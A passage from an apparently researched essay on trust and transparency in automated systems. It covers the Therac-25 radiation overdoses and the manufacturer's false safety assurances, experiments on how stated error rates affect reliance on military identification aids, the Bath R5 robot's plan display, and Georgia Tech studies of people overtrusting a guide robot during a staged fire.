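Even if the analysis of the switch had been correct, it would not have applied to the whole machine. Suppose the switch had accounted for 90% of the risk of an overdose. Eliminating that risk would have made the machine only ten times safer, because the other 10% would remain. The whole machine could have become 100,000 times safer only if all the other causes together, including the software, which AECL had not assessed, had made up no more than one part in 100,000 of the original risk.

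The staff at Yakima believed the figure. When a patient developed a striped burn on her hip, they considered the machine's blocking trays and her chemotherapy as possible causes, and even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They wrote to AECL, which replied with two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not be responsible and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". The physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed the accelerator could have malfunctioned, given such an improvement in safety. They recorded the cause as unknown and did not recognise the injury as an overdose for more than a year.

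The first overdose happened ten months before the Tyler fault was discovered. AECL's assurances were one reason for the delay, but the fault was also hard to reproduce, and US rules did not then require hospitals to report such injuries. Leveson and Turner say that nobody can determine which software errors caused the first three overdoses, so a proper investigation at Marietta might have found a different fault or none.

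The harm from the assurances is clearest at Tyler. After the March accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the message and suggested an electrical fault. An independent firm ruled that out. The hospital believed that the machine was working properly and resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction, and the machine overdosed a second patient, who died three weeks later.

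### How the hospital reproduced the fault

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and tried to reproduce the fault with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After many attempts they produced Malfunction 54 and realised that it depended on editing speed. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will.

Hager wrote down the procedure, which survives in Computing Cases' *How to Produce a Malfunction 54 on a [AECL] Therac-25 Linear Accelerator*. The user enters "X", moves the cursor to the bottom of the screen, immediately goes back to change the mode to "E" and the energy from 25 to 10, returns to the bottom, waits for "beam ready" and fires. Hager warns that this delivers about 25,000 rads in less than two seconds.

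An AECL engineer tried the next day and could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast. The speed required helps explain why AECL's testing had missed the fault. The company's quality assurance manager had told users that the software was tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. In ordinary use, operators would rarely make the particular correction within eight seconds unless they were as practised as the Tyler operator.

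### Better information or a safer machine

The Therac-25's stated capability was false, its display did not show the operator at Tyler what had happened, and she had learned from harmless stoppages to continue. Better transparency could have corrected the first problem, but only part of the other two.

AECL may have sincerely believed its false statements that an overdose was impossible, since its safety analysis had left out programming errors. Greater openness would not have revealed a fault that nobody had found. Its false statements about earlier injuries were different, because by March 1986 it knew about the injury at Hamilton and had received Yakima's report. It could have told Tyler about both without understanding either. A hospital that knew of two similar injuries would have had good reason to keep the machine switched off, and the second Tyler patient would probably have escaped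 the overdose.

AECL was also slow to explain the danger to users after it understood the problem. On 15 April 1986, it wrote to tell them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the switch, but did not describe the defect or the hazard. The FDA made AECL write to them again. At a meeting in March 1987, users asked for a printed log to help diagnose faults, an early version of the event recorder now proposed for robots. AECL replied that the computer had too little memory, and also refused to let users see the source code.

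A display that warned operators when the dose sensors were overwhelmed could have prevented some of the harm, because it would have given them a reason not to press "P". At Yakima in 1987 the operator pressed it, and AECL's measurements suggest that this doubled the dose, from 4,000–5,000 rads to 8,000–10,000. In November 1985 Canada's radiation regulator had asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend treatment, which would have removed the option to proceed. AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three. The lower limit could not have helped the first Tyler patient, because the operator pressed the key only once.

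But no error message could have prevented the first overdose, because it took less than a second and the error appeared afterwards. In the second Tyler accident, the intercom worked and the operator heard the patient moaning and ran to him without pressing "P", but he still died. To prevent the overdose, a warning would have had to appear before she turned the beam on. The machine would have needed to detect that the turntable and the beam settings did not match, and if it could do that, it could have kept the beam off.

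The Therac-20 had the same bug that killed patients in Tyler, but its independent hardware circuits kept the beam off when the bug occurred. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began to use it. He found that the students were triggering the bug by editing prescriptions in unusual ways.

A software change could also have removed that bug. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) eliminates the timing fault in simplified mathematical models of the two machines by blocking the "beam on" command until the filter is in place. But the second Yakima overdose came from a different error. The program checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero, but the counter could go no higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check.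 The FDA concluded that software alone could not assure safety, and in February 1987 it had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment.

That summer AECL agreed to replace the cryptic messages, make every dose-related interruption suspend treatment, and add hardware that checked the turntable and cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue". That is fair for the first shot but less so for the second. According to Rose, the physicist at Yakima and an AECL representative then tried to cause an accident with the modified machine by reloading the old software, reactivating the cursor key and disconnecting the safety devices one by one, but the new dose monitor still shut off the beam.

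## Telling soldiers how often an identification aid is wrong

Neither the Patriot crews nor the Therac-25 operators knew how often their machine made its most dangerous mistakes. One remedy is to tell users the error rate. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested this with aids that help soldiers spot a person or tell friend from foe. An accurate figure improved decisions in some experiments and made no difference in others. One reason is that the studies gave people different measures of reliability. A maker can truthfully call the same detector 93% or 78% reliable, depending on what they count.

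Many of the participants were students at computer screens, who could lose a small bonus but not a life.

### The camouflaged-soldier experiments

In an experiment Dzindolet and colleagues reported in 2001, students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post, for about three-quarters of a second each. About half the photographs contained a soldier, who was sometimes well camouflaged. After each photograph, the screen showed an aid's answer, "present" or "absent", and the student then decided, with no time limit, whether a soldier was there. The researchers described the aid as a program that looked for contrasts suggesting a human. They told each student that it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time.

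Misuse was measured as the probability that a student was wrong when the aid was wrong, and disuse as the probability that a student was wrong when the aid was right. Misuse was 0.27 and disuse was 0.13, and misuse was higher than disuse whatever the aid's reliability.

These two numbers don't prove that the students relied on the aid too much. Someone who copied a 90% reliable aid every time would score 1 for misuse and 0 for disuse, and would still be right on 90% of the photographs. A student might also have made the same mistake without the aid. More worryingly, the stated reliability seemed to have no effect on students' tendency to accept the aid's answer instead of looking carefully. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that it might have had an effect if students had received the information throughout the task, not just near the start.

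In a second set of experiments, students gave their own answer before they saw the aid's. At the end, the researchers told some students how many errors they and the aid had made. Each student then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's on ten random photographs. Each correct answer earned 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Of the students who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% chose their own answers. In one of these experiments, 23% of participants explained that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

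Students who chose their own answers over the aid's lost little money. For a student who was wrong 20% of the time, switching to an aid that was wrong 10% of the time would have raised the expected payment from $4.00 to $4.50. Dzindolet and colleagues think misuse dominated in one experiment and disuse in the other because of the order of the answers, since an aid that answers first saves people the effort of looking. But the tasks also differed. Students judged photographs one by one in the experiment where misuse dominated, and made a single choice between their own answers and the aid's in the other.

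Error figures had some effect on people's opinions of the aid. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, review a 2002 experiment of the same kind, in which people rated the aid more favourably if they knew how many errors it had made in total. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite a 1995 study in which publicising an alarm's trustworthiness made people less likely to ignore the alarm.

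### Explaining the errors

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three more studies using the same kind of photographs. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

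In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people used an aid for 40 trials of a memory task, and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. This helps explain why people distrust a good aid. A 90% reliable aid makes about 20 errors in 200 photographs, so a user has many occasions to lose confidence in it.

An explanation can offset this loss, but it doesn't include an error rate. A student who knows that shadows can fool the program may excuse its mistakes however many it makes. To improve calibration, the explanation would have to help students recognise the photographs on which the aid was likely to fail. The smoke example in the first section works because the operator can see the smoke. Without such a visible cue, an explanation raises trust in every answer, including the wrong ones.

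### Friend or "unknown"

Another type of aid helps a soldier decide whether to fire at someone already in view. A device on the rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. The aid identifies the target as a friend if it receives a reply and displays "unknown" if it doesn't. An unknown target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. In the experiments described below, "friend" was always correct, so only "unknown" left doubt about who the target was.

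Suppose a soldier meets 1,000 targets, 500 of them friends and 500 enemies. If a quarter of the friendly transponders fail, 125 friends and all 500 enemies appear as "unknown", so 20% of the "unknown" targets are friends. If half the transponders fail, 250 friends appear as "unknown", and their share rises to a third.

The soldier still has to combine this figure with what they can see. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates two parts of that judgement. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the soldier can tell friends from enemies. Response bias is the soldier's tendency to favour one answer over the other, in this case to treat a target as an enemy and fire.

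Each target looks more or less like an enemy, and the soldier fires if the resemblance passes some criterion. The criterion can be expressed as a ratio, β. With β = 1, the soldier fires when the target's appearance is more likely for an enemy than for a friend. With β = 4, the appearance must be at least four times as likely for an enemy. The best criterion is:

β = [P(friend) / P(enemy)] × [(value of sparing a friend + cost of shooting a friend) / (value of shooting an enemy + cost of sparing an enemy)]

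P(friend) and P(enemy) are the probabilities before the soldier considers the target's appearance. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the second fraction is 1. Without the aid, the best β is then 1, because half the targets are friends. For an "unknown" target, the best β is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 if a quarter of the transponders fail, and 0.5 if half fail. The soldier should therefore be readier to fire at an "unknown" target than at the same target without the aid, and readier still if the transponders are more reliable.

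The table shows rounded results for a soldier with a d′ of 2, who is right about 84% of the time without the aid. They are based on the assumption that the soldier never fires at a target identified as a friend.

| Transponders that fail | What the soldier does with "unknown" targets | Friends shot | Enemies spared | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | Judges by eye, β = 1 | 79 | 79 | 159 |
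| A quarter | Keeps β = 1 | 20 | 79 | 99 |
| A quarter | Uses the best criterion, β = 0.25 | 47 | 23 | 70 |
| A quarter | Fires at all of them | 125 | 0 | 125 |
| Half | Keeps β = 1 | 40 | 79 | 119 |
| Half | Uses the best criterion, β = 0.5 | 64 | 45 | 109 |
| Half | Fires at all of them | 250 | 0 | 250 |

A soldier who uses the criterion that minimises mistakes will shoot more friends than one who keeps the old criterion. If a quarter of the transponders fail, the soldier makes 29 fewer mistakes overall but kills 27 more friends. This happens because the criterion treats shooting a friend and sparing an enemy as equally bad, which few armies would do. If shooting a friend is four times as bad, the best β for an "unknown" target rises from 0.25 to 1. Deciding when to fire therefore requires a judgement about how bad each mistake is, as well as the aid's error rate.

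### Do people adjust?

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this in 2009. Their 24 participants did a simulated identification task with and without an aid whose reliability varied, and the researchers told half of them how reliable it was. They measured reliance as the shift in a participant's response bias between working without the aid and working with it. Participants who rely on the aid become readier to fire at "unknown" targets, while those who ignore it show no shift. The shift should be larger when the aid is more reliable. In the example above, the best shift on a logarithmic scale is exactly twice as large when a quarter of the transponders fail as when half do.

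Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately. According to Du and colleagues, these participants received a predictive value, the chance that the displayed answer is correct. This value is close to the first fraction in the formula, so they had little arithmetic to do. Each group had only 12 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Bryant's *Combat Identification (15au)* (2009) summarises three Canadian military experiments on trust in identification aids. Users' trust was not always well calibrated, but it guided how they used the aid.

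*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) describes a live-fire study in which 12 military police soldiers used M16 rifles fitted with an aid that was 100% or 60% reliable, while goggles reduced their vision to different degrees. The aid's reliability and the goggles both affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot at, and the effect of each depended on the other. Neither had a statistically significant effect on how many enemy targets they missed, but a study of 12 people could easily fail to detect a moderate effect.

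### Which figure to give

Du and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had conflicting results because they had told participants different things. They gave 60 students a detector meant to find people in drone photographs. In each ten-second trial, the students had to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair with a joystick and report any person in a set of four photographs. They could see only one task's display at a time. The detector sounded "Danger" if it recognised a person and otherwise stayed silent. The photographs included a person in 30% of trials.

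Each student used two detectors, one more reliable than the other, and received one of three kinds of figure. The last two columns give the results for the less reliable detector first.

| Figure given | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector | Silent trials in which students trusted the silence and didn't check | Average total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers that are correct | 74% | 90% | 47%, 80% | 10.58, 12.15 |
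| Predictive values: share of alarms that are real, and of silences that are safe | 54% and 92% | 78% and 97% | 84%, 91% | 10.97, 12.22 |
| Share of people detected, and share of empty sets that produce no alarm | 87% and 69% | 93% and 89% | 38%, 60% | 9.93, 11.38 |

The third kind of figure, the hit and correct rejection rates, worked worst. Students had to combine these rates with how often people appeared in the photographs to use them, and nobody had told them how often that was. They checked more often than the other groups, so they did worse at the joystick task. An earlier study also found no benefit from telling people a monitoring system's hit rate, but in another study people performed better when told the overall success rate of target-recognition software on four drones.

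Du and colleagues consider the predictive values the best guide to behaviour. They argue that if silence is right 97% of the time, an ideal operator would check about 3% of the silent trials. But if all silent trials look alike, the operator can't know which 3% to check, and it is best to check either all of them or none, depending on how serious a miss would be. The total scores are a better test, and students who knew the predictive values did not score significantly higher than those who knew only the overall success rate.

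None of the three figures made students significantly better at finding people in the photographs. The gain came from the joystick task, because students wasted less time checking. Their trust ratings didn't differ significantly either, so a questionnaire can miss a change in reliance.

Predictive values also have a drawback. Unlike hit rates, they depend on how common the target is, as with Patriot's missile symbols. If people had appeared in 1% of the experiment's trials instead of 30%, only about 8% of the more reliable detector's alarms would have been real, instead of 78%, though its hit rate would still have been 93%. A maker can measure the hit rate on a test range, but calculating the predictive value requires an estimate of how many enemies are nearby.

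### Likelihood displays

Some aids vary their display by how likely their answer is to be right. A likelihood alarm, for example, might use "warning" for a probable target and "caution" for a less probable one. Du and colleagues report that people generally trust and follow the stronger alert more, as they should.

The design of the display also affects how people rely on the aid. In 2011, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared four ways of showing a combat identification aid's predictive values, using either a pie chart or a random mesh, placed either with the aid's answer or apart from it. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the values appeared with the answer, and also when the display used the mesh. Bryant describes a similar result for a graphic that degraded as reliability fell, which also helped people tell friends from enemies.

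In a 2017 sonar experiment by Fletcher and colleagues, rings on the display showed how likely a signal was to have come from a real target, but they did not seem to improve people's overall ability to distinguish targets from noise.

The conflict may come partly from what researchers measured. A single reliability figure for every "unknown" doesn't show which ones are friends, so it can change a soldier's response bias but not their sensitivity. A display can improve sensitivity only if it distinguishes between individual targets and people combine that information with what they see. Even then, they may only become more cautious. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people rejected more advice, both right and wrong, when a system reported low confidence.

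### Judging reliability from experience

Soldiers who aren't told how reliable an aid is have to estimate it from use. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, 2026) tests how well people do this. It distinguishes noticing that one aid is more reliable than another from accurately estimating the reliability of either. It also varies how long people use the aid and how noticeable its errors are.

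Both conditions are likely to matter in combat. Over 20 uses, an aid that is right 90% of the time has a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer right, and an aid that is right 80% of the time has a 21% chance of getting 18 or more right. A soldier could easily conclude that the worse aid was the better one. This assumes that the soldier finds out each time whether the aid was right, but after firing at a distant "unknown" target, they may never learn who it was.

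People adapt to an aid's errors even when they aren't told how often it is wrong. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, studied software that identifies underwater mines. Designers usually set such software to give many false alarms so that it misses few mines. The number of false alarms affected participants' response bias even when they did not know the false-alarm rate.

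Gradual changes are harder to notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment in which 60 people used aids that could lose 5 or 10 percentage points of reliability without warning, over as many as 100 trials. Simple probability shows how hard such a loss is to detect. If an aid falls from 90% to 85% reliability, the expected number of errors in 100 trials rises from 10 to 15. A user who counted every error and raised the alarm at 15 would catch the change only about 54% of the time, and would raise the alarm about 7% of the time when nothing had changed.

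### When a stated figure helps and when it misleads

A stated figure is most useful when it gives the chance that the answer on the display is correct under present conditions. Users learn this poorly from experience, especially if errors are rare or go unnoticed. A figure can also correct the excessive distrust that follows a few visible mistakes, but many people will still prefer their own judgement. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) found that people still underused highly reliable aids in experiments with 208 and 163 participants. Feedback on how well people's trust matches an aid's performance may not help either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), such feedback did not make people's use of automated advice more accurate.

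An accurate figure becomes misleading when conditions change. Suppose soldiers know that 20% of "unknown" targets are friends, and the share of transponders that fail then rises from a quarter to half. If the soldiers keep using β = 0.25, they will shoot 95 friends per 1,000 targets, compared with 64 if they had the new figure. Soldiers who had never received a figure and had kept β = 1 would shoot only 40. The total number of mistakes would be about the same with the outdated figure as with none (117 and 119), but far more of those mistakes would be shootings of friends.

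The figure can also go out of date when the share of friends among the targets changes, even if the transponders work as well as before. If friends make up 90% of the targets and a quarter of their transponders fail, 69% of "unknown" targets are friends, rather than 20%. A soldier who moves from the front line to a crowded rear area therefore needs a new figure for the same aid.

Soldiers may not be able to find out how often an aid is wrong. Greg Jamieson, one of the researchers in the 2009 experiment, said in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* that makers treat the reliability of their systems as "sensitive information". So his group instead set out to tell designers how effective an aid must be before it helps a soldier.

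## Laboratory robots: what people understood and what they followed

Users can learn from an error rate how often a machine is wrong, but they need a live display to see what it is doing now. The University of Bath researchers who drew up the six inspection items built such a display. In two experiments it gave people a more accurate picture of a small search robot, but nobody had to depend on that robot. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) tested dependence by staging a fire, and nearly everyone followed a guide robot that had lost its way minutes earlier.

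### The R5 robot and its display

The Bath robot, R5, is a cheap tracked vehicle that looks for people, as a rescue robot might after a building collapse. It has infrared sensors for nearby obstacles, an ultrasonic rangefinder on a moving head, and a sensor that detects body heat. Its controller, described in *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017), follows a plan that a programmer wrote by hand. The plan is "reactive", meaning that sensor readings determine from moment to moment which part of it runs.

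The plan has six "drives", or possible goals. Each drive has a priority and a condition that releases it. A released drive starts a sequence of actions, which R5 stops if a higher-priority drive is released. The table lists the drives from highest priority to lowest.

| Drive | Condition | What R5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | R5 is near an obstacle and is not checking for a person | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery |
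| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, perhaps because R5 is stuck | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | R5 is moving but its head is not scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
| Detect Human | The heat sensor responds near an obstacle, some distance from the last confirmed person | Moves and flashes coloured lights |
| Emergency Avoid | The corner sensors detect a nearby obstacle | Backs away and turns towards the clearer side |
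| Roam | R5 is not asleep | Drives around, steering past obstacles |

Sleep's priority starts very low and rises until R5 has slept. R5 sleeps only near obstacles so that nobody trips over it in the middle of the floor. An onlooker could easily miss the purpose of the flashing lights, which is to encourage a person to move about. The movement keeps triggering the heat sensor, which confirms that someone is there.

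The display program, ABOD3, draws the plan as a tree of labelled boxes. R5 sends a wireless message whenever part of the plan runs, succeeds or fails, and ABOD3 lights up the matching box. According to Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham (2019), in *Robots That Make Sense*, a box glows more brightly the more often that part has run recently, and then fades. Because the same plan controls the robot, a lit box shows which drive is actually active. A learned policy has no written plan to draw this way.

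### What people understood

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 moving around a pen with a researcher. About half saw only the robot, and the others also saw the ABOD3 display. In the second, 55 adults watched the real robot at a science museum in Bristol. Over three days, the researchers turned a large monitor showing ABOD3 on for some periods and off for others.

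Everyone then described in their own words the robot's task, why its lights flashed and what the researcher was doing. One marker, who did not know which group each person was in, scored each answer 0, 1 or 2.

| Result | Video only | Video and display | Real robot only | Real robot and display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Average accuracy, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
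| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was "thinking" | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Average rating of its intelligence, out of 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display raised accuracy by almost one standard deviation in both experiments, a large effect that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0065 and p = 0.0013). Scores also varied more among people who saw the display, so it probably helped some of them much more than others.

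Wortham and colleagues say they counted a fourth answer in the museum experiment, which should have made the maximum score 8, but they still give the score out of 6. Robert Wortham's doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds* (2018), seems to confirm the lower maximum. It reports that accuracy never exceeded 59% in any of his experiments, and 3.52 out of 6 is 59%. The comparison between the two museum groups holds with either maximum.

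Some of the gain may have come from reading the labels. A person who sees "Detect Human" light up can write that the robot is looking for people without understanding much else. But many people did not make even this kind of connection. The video display lit up "Sleep" whenever R5 stood still with its lights off, and only one of the 23 people who saw it gave sleep as the reason for the stops. This was partly because the question was ambiguous, since R5 also stopped briefly to scan. The researchers left the question out of the scores. After they reworded it for the museum, six of the 55 visitors answered correctly.

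Many people who had seen the display still misunderstood the robot badly, including some with degrees in science or engineering. One participant thought R5 was making a three-dimensional map and might be about to throw something into a bucket. Another suggested it was looking for certain colours. Wortham and colleagues think that people without an accurate model build a plausible story from nearby objects and what they already know about robots. These stories tended to exaggerate R5's abilities, the kind of mistake that leads to overtrust.

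People's confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. Without the display, 68% of the online group said they understood the robot's objective, but their descriptions earned only 31% of the available points. The figures measure slightly different things, because the descriptions also covered the lights and the researcher.

The online group that saw the display was more likely to say that R5 was "thinking". This result was only just significant, and the museum experiment did not clearly replicate it. The researchers had expected the display to make people less likely to describe the robot in human terms. They suggest that people think moving around a room is easy, so they were surprised by how many steps it involves. Neither display group rated R5 as significantly more intelligent.

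### The muttering robot and other versions

In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had R5 announce its decisions aloud as it made them, so that people who could not look at a screen could still understand what it was doing. In initial experiments, this improved people's understanding about as much as the screen did.

Speech may also make people too confident. Wortham found that people who watched a video of the talking robot were much more likely to say they understood it, and he suggests that talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones. He also tried a bee-like cover on R5. The cover seemed to draw people's attention to the robot itself, which improved their understanding, but away from the display, which then helped them less.

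Rotsidis and colleagues moved the display to a phone, which overlaid the plan on a live camera view of the robot. They expected the 45 people in their experiment to form more accurate mental models with the app, but the results they report are ratings of how the robot seemed. They conclude that the app made R5 seem more alive, lively and friendly. However, the paper is inconsistent about which group had the app, and on one reading the app had the opposite effect. They also say that the app increases trust, although none of the reported ratings measured trust.

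None of the R5 experiments tested reliance, for example by having people decide whether to search a room again after R5 had found nobody there. The accuracy questions did not cover reliability either. R5's heat sensor responds to animals as well as people, and the researchers admit that it is not a very accurate detector. ABOD3 shows when R5 is checking for a person, but not how often the check fails. A visitor who answered every accuracy question correctly could therefore know exactly what R5 was doing without knowing whether to believe the result. Of the six inspection items, ABOD3 covers goals and progress much better than reliability.

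Better understanding does not necessarily produce better trust, either. Wortham and Theodorou (2017, *Robot transparency, trust and utility*) reviewed earlier research and found that transparency, trust and utility are related in complex ways, especially outside industry.

### A guide robot in a staged fire

*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the Georgia Tech experiment, which measured what people did. Volunteers, most of them students, followed a brightly coloured robot to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. The robot was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and a hidden researcher steered it. On some trips it went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before reaching the right one.

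While the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through, which was in another direction.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, even though half of them had just seen it perform badly. This is more striking because people in real evacuations tend to leave by the door they entered, even when another exit is closer.

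To find out what would make people stop following the robot, the researchers then tested three variations with 16 more people. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* lists these as a broken robot, an immobilised robot and incorrect guidance. In one variation, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told the participants it had broken down. In the incorrect-guidance variation, which had six participants, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Most people still did not take the safe route back to the entrance.

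In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Paul Robinette, who ran the study, said that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) implies that only two left by that exit. Either way, at least 26 of the 29 people who had seen some kind of failure followed the robot or stayed with it.

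### The same test on a computer

Virtual versions of the experiment gave a very different result. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited 129 people online to escape from a simulated office building. Participants had to find the exit within 30 seconds for their character to survive. Before each of two rounds, they chose whether to use a guide robot. The robot went straight to the exit, took a roundabout 90-second route, or stopped in a corner with no exit.

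About 70% chose the robot in the first round. About half of those whose robot failed gave it up in the second round, compared with 3% of those whose robot had done well. Whether the robot had wandered or stopped in the wrong place made little difference.

The stakes affected the result. In a version where people played for a bonus of up to $1 instead of their character's survival, more of them chose the robot at first, and use of it fell by only 30% after a failure, even though they reported trusting it less. According to Wagner and colleagues, some of those who no longer trusted the robot kept using it because they thought it was better than having no guide. Like the soldier who always sends the robot to the bomb, they relied on it without trusting it much.

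The figures apply only to failures that people could recognise. In pilot tests, Robinette and colleagues tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Others did not realise that a robot stuck against a wall had failed. The researchers dropped these failures from the experiment, but a real guide robot could fail in the same ways. A display like ABOD3 might be most useful for such failures, because it could show that the robot was repeating the same step without making progress.

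In another virtual experiment, people became more willing to follow a robot that had failed if it apologised at the right time. Wagner's slides quote the apology, "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here", and a promise to be a better guide next time. Neither is evidence that the robot has improved. Such messages can raise trust whether or not the robot is reliable, just as explanations made students trust an unreliable identification aid.

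### Why people followed the robot through the smoke

Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the results on the computer and in the hallway. If half of all people abandoned a guide robot after seeing it fail, the probability that all 13 participants would follow it would be one in 8,192. But 13 people is a small sample, and all of them could plausibly follow the robot even if up to about a fifth of people would refuse.

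Following the robot may have been reasonable in the main experiment. It pointed to an exit, and a robot that cannot find a meeting room may still be able to locate exits. Most participants said they had noticed the earlier error, so they may have judged it irrelevant. The dark room is a better test of overtrust, but only six people faced it.

The participants may also not have felt in danger. Some told the researchers they thought the smoke was part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled it but did not feel an immediate threat. Ethical rules prevent researchers from putting people in real danger, so every experiment of this kind has this weakness. However, Wagner and colleagues report that participants followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic. The online participants were in even less danger, since they were probably at home.

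Another difference is that the online software asked participants before each round whether they wanted the robot, which reminded them that they could refuse. Nobody asked participants in the hallway, and many looked only at the robot and never noticed the exit sign. Wagner and colleagues accept that following the robot in this way may not count as trust under their definition, which requires a person to know that there is an alternative. Afterwards, 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but the researchers suspect that people inferred this from what they had just done.

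The robot's physical presence may have mattered too. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction by video from another room.

The words on a robot's side may also make people trust it more. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) report that several participants said the lit sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot" made the robot seem more legitimate. Nothing supported the capability stated on the sign, since a person was steering the robot and it had just performed badly.

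To test whether people are more likely to admit a robot that looks legitimate, Booth and colleagues put a remote-controlled robot outside locked student dormitories at Harvard University and had it ask people to let it in. Three of 16 people who were alone let the plain robot in. When the robot carried a box of cookies and the name of an invented delivery company, 16 of 21 did. Groups let the plain robot in more often than people who were alone, in 10 of 14 cases. Of the 15 individuals and groups who thought the robot might be a bomb threat, 13 still let it in. Less than a week earlier, the university had emailed students a warning about thieves who follow residents through the doors.

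Most people who were alone refused to open the door for the plain robot, and opening a door for a robot is different from following it out of a fire. But a label and a plausible errand made people four times as likely to help, so the experiment is still a warning about stated capabilities.

The Georgia Tech results also limit what can be expected of a display like ABOD3. Most participants already knew that the robot had made a mistake, so a more accurate picture of its earlier behaviour would have told them little. They needed to know whether it could detect the fire, whether anyone had checked the route, and that there was another way out. A display showing that the robot had no information about the smoke might have changed their behaviour, but the experiment did not include one.

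### Later evacuation experiments

Alan Wagner, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, continued this work at Pennsylvania State University. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) filmed 14 people during robot-guided evacuations. They used the recordings to predict how evacuees move, not to find out when evacuees should trust the robot.

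*Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a larger series with nearly 70 people. A smoke alarm went off without warning, and each person could follow a robot to an unfamiliar exit or leave the way they had come in. The paper also reports a simulation in which people could follow either the robot or a crowd running towards a different exit, and most followed the crowd. This suggests that whether people follow a robot in an emergency depends on what else is happening. The 2016 participants had no crowd to follow, which may partly explain why they followed the robot.

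In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) draws on simulations, virtual reality and physical experiments, and still concludes that people tend to overtrust robots and rely on them when they should not. He has a long-standing interest in the question, but his own group's simulations include some of the best evidence that people do react to failure.

### Operators who can take over

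An evacuee can only follow a guide robot or ignore it, but the operator of a search robot can often take the controls. The operator therefore decides repeatedly when to switch between manual and automatic control. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) studied these decisions with a robot whose reliability changed during a run. When it became less reliable, people trusted it less and changed how often and when they switched. But their trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance, so an operator who steers badly during a difficult stretch may misjudge the robot.

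The timing of a switch between robot and manual control can matter as much as the decision to make it. Suppose a robot makes the right choice 90% of the time, drops to 50% for a while and then recovers, while an operator driving by hand is right 75% of the time throughout. With 100 choices in each of the three periods, an operator who never intervenes gets 230 right, and one who takes over for exactly the bad period gets 255. An operator who notices the problem late, and drives by hand only in the third period, after the robot has recovered, gets 215. That is worse than either leaving the robot alone or driving by hand throughout, which would get 225 right.

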